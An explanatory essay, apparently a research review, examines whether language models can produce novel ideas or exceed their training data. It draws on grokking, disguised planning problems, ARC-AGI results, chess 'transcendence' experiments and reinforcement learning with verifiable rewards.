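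A fair measure would reward novelty only when it comes with quality, which is why the standard definition of creativity requires both. Tim Rocktäschel and colleagues at Google DeepMind try to capture this in their definition of an open-ended system. Its outputs must be novel to an observer, meaning that they become harder to predict from what the observer knew at any fixed time. They must also be learnable, meaning that seeing more of them makes the next ones easier to predict. Static on an old television is endlessly novel, but there is nothing to learn from it. Budd and Scarfe think that language models have the opposite problem, and quote Stanley's comparison with a bedtime story that is new but unremarkable.

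Tests of creative thinking give a more mixed picture. GPT-4 outscored people on three tests of divergent thinking, including one that involves listing unusual uses for a common object. These tests mostly reward range, and a model trained on an enormous amount of text has plenty of it. The MacGyver benchmark requires solutions that would work, such as a way to heat leftover pizza in a hotel room with an iron, some foil and a hairdryer. Human judges rated people above all seven models tested, but GPT-4 came close. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

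The essay is inconsistent about whether models can tell good ideas from bad. Budd and Scarfe write that models recognise good solutions more easily than they produce them, and that a model that invents a citation can often spot that it is fake. But they also recommend working with AI because people are better at evaluating ideas and models are better at generating them. The inconsistency matters because a model that could reliably judge its own ideas would need much less human help.

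### Concessions and a revised version

Budd and Scarfe explicitly leave open the possibility that AI could be creative. They think a future system could have the understanding they describe if a mind depends on the structure of its computation and not the material it runs on, perhaps after the system learns from the physical world as well as from text. They count a famous move by AlphaGo as an authentic discovery. They also accept that language models have contributed to new mathematics when an outside program checked the models' proposals, though they credit the understanding to the checker. Similarly, they say expert users may supply the good judgement in a conversation and then credit the model for it. For now, they recommend that people and AI systems work together.

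In June 2026 a user of CreativeApplications.Net, a site for digital artists, posted the abstract of what appears to be a revised version of the essay (atomless, 2026, *why creativity cannot be interpolated*). The abstract puts more weight on constraints than the earlier version did. Some constraints are built into matter, some are built into a particular system, and others exist as models that one can manipulate, transfer and vary. It describes understanding as the ability to move between perspectives with different constraints and integrate them. The abstract also grants that language models are "convincingly coherent within any single frame". This is a real concession, because in January Scarfe and Budd had called the models' outputs incoherent. Their remaining complaint is that the models have "no trajectory of their own" and need a human to supply the grounding.

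### Which premises carry the conclusion?

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise, so the conclusion depends on the other two. The essay contains a counterexample to the second. Budd and Scarfe write that evolution produced the entire tree of life "with no understanding at all", and offer this as proof that creativity does not need intelligence. But if evolution is creative and understands nothing, creativity does not need phylogenetic understanding either.

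They could reply that evolution respects phylogeny without understanding it, because every organism inherits a working body plan and changes it slightly. That would save the premise by weakening it to the claim that a creative process must preserve useful structure and build on it. A language model could in principle do this, because much of its training data records how ideas developed from earlier ones, in textbooks that build up to a result and papers that extend earlier papers. Kumar and colleagues object that a model learns arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it may never build calculus on arithmetic. This concern about training order is serious, but it is not yet clear how much the order matters for a model that sees so many examples of both.

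The third premise then needs evidence that language models lack this kind of structure. The n-gram rules don't provide it, the Creativity Index measures something else, and the memorisation argument concerns an ideal that no language model reaches. The remaining evidence is the skull, which applies by analogy, and the signs of fractured knowledge in arithmetic and Othello. This evidence makes it plausible that language models store some of their knowledge in fragments, and that this hurts their performance most where examples are rare. It doesn't establish that everything new in a model's output is recombination.

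Researchers can test the plausible part without agreeing on what understanding is. If a model has stored a rule in fragments tied to familiar cases, it should do much worse on unfamiliar cases that follow the same rule.

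## How do models cope with tasks unlike their training data?

The clearest tests come from small networks trained from scratch, because the experimenters choose every training example. For commercial models, researchers have to rely on disguised problems, newly generated problems and puzzles they keep secret.

### A network that learned clock arithmetic

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap around at 113 as hours do on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, and subtracting 113 leaves 13. They trained the network on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums (30%) and tested it on the rest. Like the network that learned division modulo 97, it memorised its training sums long before it could do new ones, but after around 10,000 passes through the training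 data it got nearly all the new ones right.

A look-up table could not answer a new sum, because it would have no entry for it. The nearest entry wouldn't help either. For 55 + 71, the entry for 55 + 70 would give 12, which is wrong. A table that ignored the order of the two numbers could use 71 + 55 instead, but the reversed sum would be in the training data only about 30% of the time.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what the network does instead. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, combines the two angles using the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and then gives every possible answer c a score built from terms of the form

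cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer, but with a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high. The network therefore adds five such terms, with frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which all peak together only at the correct answer. If the five terms are weighted equally, then for 55 + 71 the answer 13 scores 5 and its neighbour 14 scores about −2. To check this, the researchers deleted these five frequencies from the network, and its performance fell to chance. When they deleted the other 95% of frequencies instead, performance improved slightly.

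In the strict geometric sense, every new sum is extrapolation, because the network receives each number as a list of 113 entries, with a single 1 and 112 zeros, and no pair of such lists is a weighted average of other pairs. But the task is not new in any interesting way, since every number from 0 to 112 appeared in the training data dozens of times and only the pairings were new. The network can't multiply numbers or add them modulo 114, and it can't even take the number 113 as input. The experiment shows that training on examples can produce a rule that covers all cases of one kind, which is different from coping with a new kind of problem.

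The circular mechanism had been growing steadily inside the network, but accuracy on new sums jumped only as training removed the memorised answers, so the change from failure to success looks sudden from outside. Someone measuring the mechanism could have anticipated the change, although Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure only because they had already analysed the inner workings of a fully trained network.

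*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, describes a theory proposed by Varma and colleagues, in which memorisation and the general rule compete and training favours whichever achieves its results with smaller weights. Memorising needs larger weights with each extra example, while the rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. They therefore predicted that a network that had learned the rule would lose it again if training continued on a small enough set of examples. Their experiments confirmed this, so in this small case researchers could predict a failure from the amount of training data.

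### Reasoning steps in an artificial world

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) also trains models from scratch, this time to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. The paper hypothesizes that these steps approximate the ones in the training data, and so should get worse as questions differ more from that data. To test this, the researchers varied the task, the length of the reasoning and the format of the question in DataAlchemy, an artificial environment they built to control everything the models saw. They conclude that this reasoning is "a brittle mirage" once it goes beyond the training distribution.

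Some failures of this type are easy to predict. Suppose every training problem takes four steps. The rules "do four steps" and "do as many steps as the problem needs" then fit the data equally well, and a model that learns the first will fail on a problem that needs five. Marcus's even-number network failed for a similar reason.

This also suggests a rival explanation, that the models' training data was too uniform to teach them anything more general. Large language models train on problems of many lengths and formats, which rules out a lot of narrow rules. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning can fail in this way, but it didn't measure how often this happens in commercial models.

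### Planning with the names disguised

Blocksworld is a classic planning problem in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. Language models have seen many descriptions of it, so Kambhampati's group made a version that keeps the rules but changes the words. In the example from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), b "craves" c when block b is on top of block c. The correct plan for getting c on top of b instead is to "feast" b c (take b off c), "succumb" b (put b down), "attack" c (pick c up) and "overcome" c b (stack c on b). A conventional planning program uses only the rules, so it does equally well with either vocabulary.

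Early language models coped poorly with unfamiliar tasks. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests, reports that GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 Blocksworld problems disguised with misleading words and 12 of 600 disguised with random ones. The paper argues that GPT-4's better results on ordinary Blocksworld were therefore more likely to come from pattern matching than from reasoning, which should still work when the names change. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports an even clearer failure, in which a language model trained to write plans, but never on disguised problems, produced no valid plans for disguised Blocksworld. It tended to ignore the new vocabulary and write actions from the original problem.

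OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the same group found that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random ones. These problems had only three to five blocks. Its accuracy also fell quickly on harder problems with ordinary wording, so unfamiliar words were not its only difficulty.

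Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a larger test with newer models in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems from eight planning domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They then replaced all the names with random strings and checked every plan with a program. The models could not use tools.

| System | Plain names (of 360) | Disguised names (of 360) | Ratio |
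|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 100% |

The same disguise ruined GPT-4.1's performance but barely affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's. If disguised problems lie beyond a boundary, that boundary differs from model to model and has almost disappeared for the best model here. Kambhampati's group correctly predicted that disguises would hurt performance, but anyone extrapolating from GPT-4's results would have badly underestimated the models that soon followed.

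Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on the disguised problems doesn't appear to depend on recognising the originals and recalling what it learned about them. Corrêa and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, but never recognised the other four. If recognition explained its success, the disguise should have reduced the number of problems it solved much more in the unrecognised domains. Instead, it solved seven fewer in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

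The remaining loss may be partly due to the difficulty of keeping long random strings apart, which people also find hard. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on the disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. This extra work seems to have made up for most of the unfamiliarity, which suggests that unfamiliarity makes problems gradually harder rather than setting a fixed limit on what the model can solve.

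### Puzzles that nobody could have memorised

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019 to test how well a system copes with puzzles it has never seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, keeps some of the puzzles secret.

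GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored about 10% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, answering without first reasoning at length. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that two months before GPT-4.5's release, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which does reason at length, had scored 76%, or 88% with more computation. The secret puzzles were new to both models, although OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public ones. Training on more text evidently didn't help GPT-4.5 much with unfamiliar puzzles.

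The second version, ARC-AGI-2, was meant to be considerably harder. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the secret puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% and that three other teams also passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, running without internet access on four modest graphics processors. Several copies of an open model write and test programs that carry out the transformation, much as Ryan Greenblatt had an earlier model do in 2024. A further step then revises the results.

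The third version replaced the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. Players have to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use this on harder levels. When ARC Prize (2026) launched it in March, people scored 100% and the leading AI systems scored 0.26%. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, the blogger ddxgz found these two scores surprisingly low. The gap between people and AI systems did not last, but at the time it looked very much like the sharp boundary that critics of AI had described.

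| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Only the model's own notes carried forward | Reasoning carried forward too |
|---|---|---|
| Leading systems, March | 0.26% | – |
| GPT-5.5, spring | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, by December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, by December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, by December | 81.2% | – |

The two columns of scores differ because the software around the model differs. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the other also keeps its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company was puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics. The score tripled when the model could keep its reasoning and compress long histories. It also completed all six levels of a game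 in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Part of the apparent inability to handle unfamiliar games therefore came from a loss of memory between moves.

Memory can't explain the whole change, because scores in the standard set-up also rose from under 1% to 81%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models fail whenever a task is new.

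The best rival explanation for the rise in scores is that the type of game was no longer new. ARC Prize keeps a hidden set of games, so nobody could have memorised them, but some games have been public since March, and developers could have trained later models on thousands of similar ones. Outsiders can't tell how much they did this. If they did, the test was closer to the training data, and the higher scores are weaker evidence that the models can cope with novelty. The models would still have had to work out the rules of each hidden game while playing it, but they did not have to invent anything. Faisal reports that the foundation is now preparing a fourth version about creating new ideas.

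### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct grid doesn't prove that a model found the rule the puzzle's designer had in mind. Beger and colleagues studied this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler test cases built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They asked three models to give both the answer and their rule. With the grids written as numbers, o3 got 77.1% right, compared with 73% for people.

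In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule worked for all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and a person looking at the picture would not think to use them.

Beger and colleagues classified the stated rules by hand. When o3 could run Python code, about 27% of its correct answers were based on an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers. The stated rules seem to be a reasonable guide to what the models did, since they matched the grids the models produced in over 90% of the cases checked.

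The comparison with people is less clear than these two figures make it look. People saw pictures rather than numbers, so they couldn't use the numerical shortcuts. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. Depending on what those rules were, people solved between 54% and 68% of all the tasks using an intended rule, compared with roughly 55% for o3. So o3 may have found the intended rule as often as people did, and solved additional tasks using unintended rules.

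These shortcuts matter because they make some failures predictable. If a model relies on the colour numbers, renumbering the colours should lower its score, even though the puzzles would look the same to a person. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 indicated that models were overfitted to the standard numbering. This is better evidence than a low score alone, because it tests a prediction about where a specific rule will fail.

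When the models received the same puzzles as images, o3's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 5.6%. With Python tools, o3 answered 29.2% of the image puzzles correctly but stated an intended rule for 40% of them. The models often misjudged the size of the grid. Much of the failure therefore came from reading the picture or drawing the answer, so accuracy alone understated the models' grasp of the concepts.

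### A boundary or a gradual decline?

If a model either had a puzzle's rule or lacked it, it would get all of the puzzle's test cases right or nearly all of them wrong. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ConceptARC at Scale* by generating 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. If it had either had or lacked each rule, it should have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles, but every model did so in fewer than 24%. If Qwen had instead succeeded on each grid independently with a probability of 0.635, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles (0.635^10). Its actual performance was between these two predictions. Careless slips could explain part of the inconsistency, as could rules that cover most variations of a puzzle but not all.

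Qwen's accuracy also varied a lot by concept. It was above 80% for finding the centre of something or extending a line to the edge of the grid, but only 33% for counting and 36% for deciding whether things were the same or different. These are familiar concepts, and counting is common in children's books, so anyone predicting the model's failures from how common an idea is in text would probably have got this wrong.

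Mondorf and colleagues also tested two small models trained from scratch on data from their own generator. These models were trained on far more puzzles of this exact type than Qwen was, but they averaged only 18% and 7%. They were also far smaller than Qwen, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data. Still, it shows that training on similar puzzles doesn't guarantee success, and that a broadly trained model can do better even when the puzzles are less like its training data.

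*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses programming problems to push a model away from its habits one step at a time. The model first solves a problem using any method. A second program then forbids something the solution relied on, such as a particular operator. Each time the model finds another solution, the program adds another restriction, until the model has failed three times. Even Gemini 3 Pro solved fewer than 60% of the benchmark's problems on its first attempt.

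Wang and colleagues found that larger models were much better at combining ideas from different areas of programming, but only slightly better at exploring solutions under restrictions. The larger models' solutions were more often correct and less often unusual. These findings fit Budd and Scarfe's view that language models are best at combinational creativity. But they don't support a fixed limit, because models that reasoned before answering did better on the restricted problems.

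Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole decline. Each restriction also makes the problem harder by removing the most obvious remaining solution, so human programmers would presumably struggle more too. The planning results have the same ambiguity, since o1 also did worse on longer problems in familiar words. Researchers could separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty by comparing familiar and unfamiliar tasks that people find equally difficult.

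## Does learning from human examples limit a model to what humans knew?

Some people argue that this question needs no experiments, because everything in a model came from its training data and so it can do nothing beyond that data. The idea dates back at least to the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" (quoted by Budd and Scarfe). According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), the prevailing view is a modern version of this idea, in which a model can at best match the process that generated its data, so a model trained on human text should not surpass human intelligence. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) also says that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform the expert it imitates.

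The argument also depends on the premise that a system can do only what was already done in the material that shaped it. Column addition shows that this is false. A child learning to add has to know 200 cases, which are the 100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry. The child can then add any two 1,000-digit numbers by working through the columns from right to left. There are about 10^2000 such pairs, and almost none of them have ever been added.

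The example separates three things that people often conflate when arguing about AI. The data are the 200 cases, the function is the ability to add one column, and the process is going from column to column until the digits run out. In a language model, the function is the trained network, and the process is an ordinary program that picks a token from the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training data shape the function, but they don't determine how many times the program runs it, how the program chooses among the probabilities, or what new information enters the text.

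### A fixed amount of work for each token

A transformer consists of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. One pass through all the layers produces the probabilities for the next token. A model with 100 layers does 100 rounds of work in a pass, whether the next token completes "2 + 2 =" or a difficult proof. In each round the model does an enormous number of calculations in parallel, but within one pass it can't do a long series of calculations that each depend on the one before.

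The obvious way to check whether two stations on a railway map are connected is to follow the lines from station to station, which takes more steps as the map grows. *Let Me Think!* (2025) applies known results about transformers to this problem. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what a family of shallow circuits called TC0 can compute. These circuits can get wider as the input grows, but not deeper. Under standard assumptions in the theory of computation, they can't decide whether two points are connected in networks of every size, so a transformer can't do so in one pass, however good its training data are.

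A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, because each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. It could list the stations it has reached so far and extend the list a little each time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer's number of layers limits how many calculations it can do in sequence, and that writing T intermediate tokens raises this limit to T.

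Writing out intermediate steps helps a transformer more when it can write more of them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a transformer gains only a little if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can recognise any pattern that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if there is no cap on the number of steps. In the proofs, the written tokens record the machine's state and the contents of its memory, and the transformer works out the machine's next step from them.

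So a next-token predictor can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can. This means that suitable weights exist, but *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* cautions that training may not find them. Long computations also leave more room for mistakes. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself has a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps without an error.

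### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that the intelligence of the people who wrote the training text does not limit the abilities that training rewards. He imagined a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The writer could choose 83 and 97, multiply them, and put 8,051 first. A model reads from left to right, so it sees 8,051 and has to predict 83. This requires factoring the product, which takes vastly more work than the writer's multiplication when the primes are large.

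The training loss reflects this difference. There are about 4 × 10^97 primes with a hundred digits. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all of them has a loss of about 225 on the first prime, compared with 2.30 for the model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.1. A model that could factor the product would have a loss close to zero.

Less artificial cases are common. Scientists writing the results section of a paper don't have to foresee the result, because they have run the experiment. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors who record cases of a disease they don't understand. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctors write this down. To predict the word "fever" reliably before reading it, a model would need to know something about the disease that the doctors don't.

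A model that learned something no human knew might not reveal it in its ordinary answers. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, imagines a model trained on astronomical records that contain a pattern no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks the model where Venus will be on 16 June, it should give the same wrong answer an astronomer would. But if given the opening of an observation record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should continue with the true position.

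The obvious reply to Yudkowsky is that training doesn't necessarily achieve what the loss rewards. He agrees that the models obviously won't factor large numbers in this way. Gradient descent could find a fast method of factoring, if one exists, only if a series of small improvements led to it, and there may be no such series. The method would also have to fit into a single pass through the model. The same text contains countless easier regularities that lower the loss sooner, and a model can memorise a list of primes that appears often enough.

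Yudkowsky also overstated his case when he called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Critics answered that brains also predict what the senses will deliver next, and that this task has no upper limit on skill either. He then retreated to the narrower claim that training continues to reward better prediction beyond human ability. That claim refutes the idea that training on human text must limit a model to human ability, but it doesn't show how far training actually gets.

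*From Entropy to Epiplexity* tests this in a small experiment with Rule 30, a simple rule that generates a pattern of black and white cells by working out each row from the one before. The researchers trained a language model to predict the result with some of the starting cells hidden. The model had to infer those cells, which takes exponentially more computation as more are hidden. With a few cells hidden, the model learned more structure, by the paper's measure, than when it could see them all. Harder prediction can therefore teach a model more than it would need to generate the data, as long as it has enough computation.

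### How an imitator can beat the players it imitates

A model can also outperform its sources without inferring anything they didn't know. Suppose that in some chess position players choose the best move 40% of the time, and otherwise make one of six errors, each 10% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly assigns the same probabilities to these moves. It errs as often as the players do if it picks moves at random with those probabilities, but never errs if it always picks the most likely move. Over ten such positions, a player would have a 0.4^10 chance of choosing the best move every time, or about one in ten thousand, while a model that picks the most likely move would always do so.

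Most programs that run language models can be set anywhere between these two extremes, using a parameter called the temperature. At temperature τ, the program raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely choice.

It matters a lot whether the players make different mistakes or the same one. Suppose instead that 40% of the players still choose the best move, but half make the same mistake and the other 10% make some other mistake.

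| Temperature | Chance of the best move, scattered errors | Chance of the best move, shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

With a shared error, an imitator that always takes the likeliest move does worse than the players it learned from.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) analysed this effect and tested it on real games. They first proved that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat the best expert if every expert is equally likely to have supplied any given example. Its average score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. The common intuition about imitation is therefore correct for a model that reproduces its data faithfully. The improvement comes from the program that uses the model's probabilities to choose an output.

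The experiment used transformers with 50 million weights, trained on records of human games from the chess website Lichess. The training text contained only the moves and results, not the rules or any depiction of the board. One model trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels, which gave it a rating.

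At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450. A player rated 1450 would normally score about 93% of the points against someone rated 1000. The model trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Zhang and colleagues also found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning for the weakest players' model by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment. The model's choice matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. It was still far from the perfect player in the 40% example, evidently because weak players make many of the same errors.

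They think the third model failed because a player rated 1500 is not just a careless player rated 2000, whereas a player rated 1000 does resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes. They support this by showing that the moves people chose in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. The explanation is reasonable, but they compared only three groups of players and left out most middle-game positions because those occur only once. Alternatively, such a small network, playing without a board, may be unable to get much beyond 1500 whatever it trains on.

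Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't. In the 40% example, the winning move is also the move the players choose most often.

### Knowledge spread among many people

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using facts about an invented world. They created artificial experts, gave each one some true beliefs and some false ones, and trained language models on paragraphs the experts wrote. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right but made independent mistakes, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The correct answer could be the most common one even when only 20% of the experts gave it, because the wrong answers were spread over many alternatives.

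Real people share misconceptions, so the experiment also tested whether a model can benefit from people writing mostly about what they know. Imagine a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's, for an average of 70%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the cryptographer 80% of the text about cryptography, a faithful imitator is right in either field with a probability of

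0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

This beats both experts even at temperature 1, because they are no longer equally likely to have written any given passage. If they wrote equally about both fields, the advantage would disappear. In the artificial world, models came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. The drawback, Cunningham points out, is that a model will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

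Abreu and colleagues then asked the model questions that none of the experts could answer. For instance, one expert might know where a person was born and another which river runs through that town, while neither knows which river runs through the person's birthplace. The model had seen 80,000 such two-step facts, but always with both steps known to the same expert. When the steps belonged to different experts, it got 34% right, compared with 20% for shortcuts based on which words occur together. Adding more varied phrasing raised the model's score only to 37%.

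Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate fact before answering. Once it has named the town, some expert could answer the rest of the question. The model had the same facts available with or without the written step, but writing it gave the model another pass in which to use them.

Cunningham distinguishes several grades of superhuman performance. He calls it strong if the model beats the best single person over a whole set of questions, and super-strong if, on each question, it beats the person who answers that question best. A model can reach the strong grade by averaging away mistakes and drawing on specialists. The two-step answers reach the super-strong grade on a very small scale, since no expert knew them. In 2023 Cunningham could not think of a clear question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could, but that was before the discoveries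 of 2025 and 2026.

He thinks interpolation is one mechanism that could lead to very strong performance. If one person has surveyed the west of a region and another the east, a model that learns from both may estimate the height of the land in between better than either of them. So a model that only interpolates can still give correct answers that nobody who contributed to its training data knew. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't cover "skill discovery", and none of their experiments required the model to develop a new kind of skill.

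### The comparison with evolution

People who reject the limit often compare training with evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but *Good Bings copy, great Bings steal* lists atomic physics, coding and writing epic poems among the things people can do that evolution can't have optimised them for. This is a good counterexample to the missing premise that a system's abilities can't go well beyond what the process that produced it selected for.

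Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that a model's internal calculations need not look like guesses about which word usually comes next, just as a person working on a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction, even though evolution selected for it. He cites Anthropic research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents quantities such as its position in the line as points along helices in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the helices. These helices are similar to the circles in the network that learned clock arithmetic.

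But the comparison fails in several places. Alexander admits that the simple version confuses two levels. The genome is far too small to contain a vocabulary or a physics course, so evolution produced a way of learning, which people then used to learn physics from experience. The company that designs the model corresponds to evolution, while training on text is more like a person's education.

People also keep learning after their education. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that what a model learns during a conversation vanishes when the conversation ends, whereas people accumulate knowledge over time. Physics took generations of such accumulation and many experiments. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that imitation cannot teach a model to learn in this open-ended way, although he thinks it supplies most of current models'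 ability. If developers wrote a program that kept collecting data and retraining the model, he would credit the new learning to that program. If he is right, the learned function is limited, but a larger system that includes the retraining program could still overcome that limit.

The most important difference is that natural selection doesn't imitate anything. It favours whatever works, including behaviour that no earlier organism showed, so it is closer to reinforcement learning than to text prediction. Humans' success at physics is therefore weak evidence about how far imitation alone can go. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* gives the example of AlphaGo, which trained on human games and went on to beat the best human players. This example has the same problem, because AlphaGo also improved by playing against itself and searched through possible moves during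 each game.

### What does the origin of a representation constrain?

A representation is how a network encodes something internally, such as the angles that stand for numbers in clock arithmetic. The data a network learned its representations from do limit the information it has. For example, no amount of computation will let a network determine how a coin will land from text written before the toss.

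Mathematics is different because a model that has learned the axioms and rules of inference has all the information it needs for any proof they allow. If it can't find the proof, it needs more computation or a better choice of steps. Some scientific questions are similar, because published measurements may already imply an answer that nobody has worked out, as in Cunningham's astronomical records. Others require a new observation, which a model can receive through its prompt or tools even though its weights stay the same.

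The data also influence which ideas a model is likely to produce. Suppose one chess player in a hundred finds a brilliant move, and a model trained on their games gives that move a 1% probability. At a temperature close to zero, the model will almost never play it, because low temperatures suppress rare good ideas along with rare blunders. At a temperature of 1, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of including the move at least once, but the system would still need some way to recognise it.

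## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often recognise a correct answer, either by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running a program against a set of tests. Researchers call anything that checks answers in this way a verifier. Developers also use verifiers to train reasoning models such as o1, a method usually known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model learns from its own attempts instead of human examples. Many researchers doubt that this frees it from whatever limits imitation imposes, because the attempts come from a model that learned by imitation.

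### One round of training

The training program gives the model a problem and has it write several attempts, typically 8 or 16. Because it picks tokens at random, the attempts differ. The verifier gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common version of the method, called GRPO, the program then scores each attempt as

(r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

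If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempts score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these scores.

Developers can use the method on any problem with a known answer, because nobody has to write out a solution. But if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in a group of eight. If it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, the chance is less than one in ten thousand.

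### What a reward does to the probabilities

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Let p0(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to an output y, and p(y) the probability after training. The training then aims to maximise

average reward − β × (distance of p from p0)

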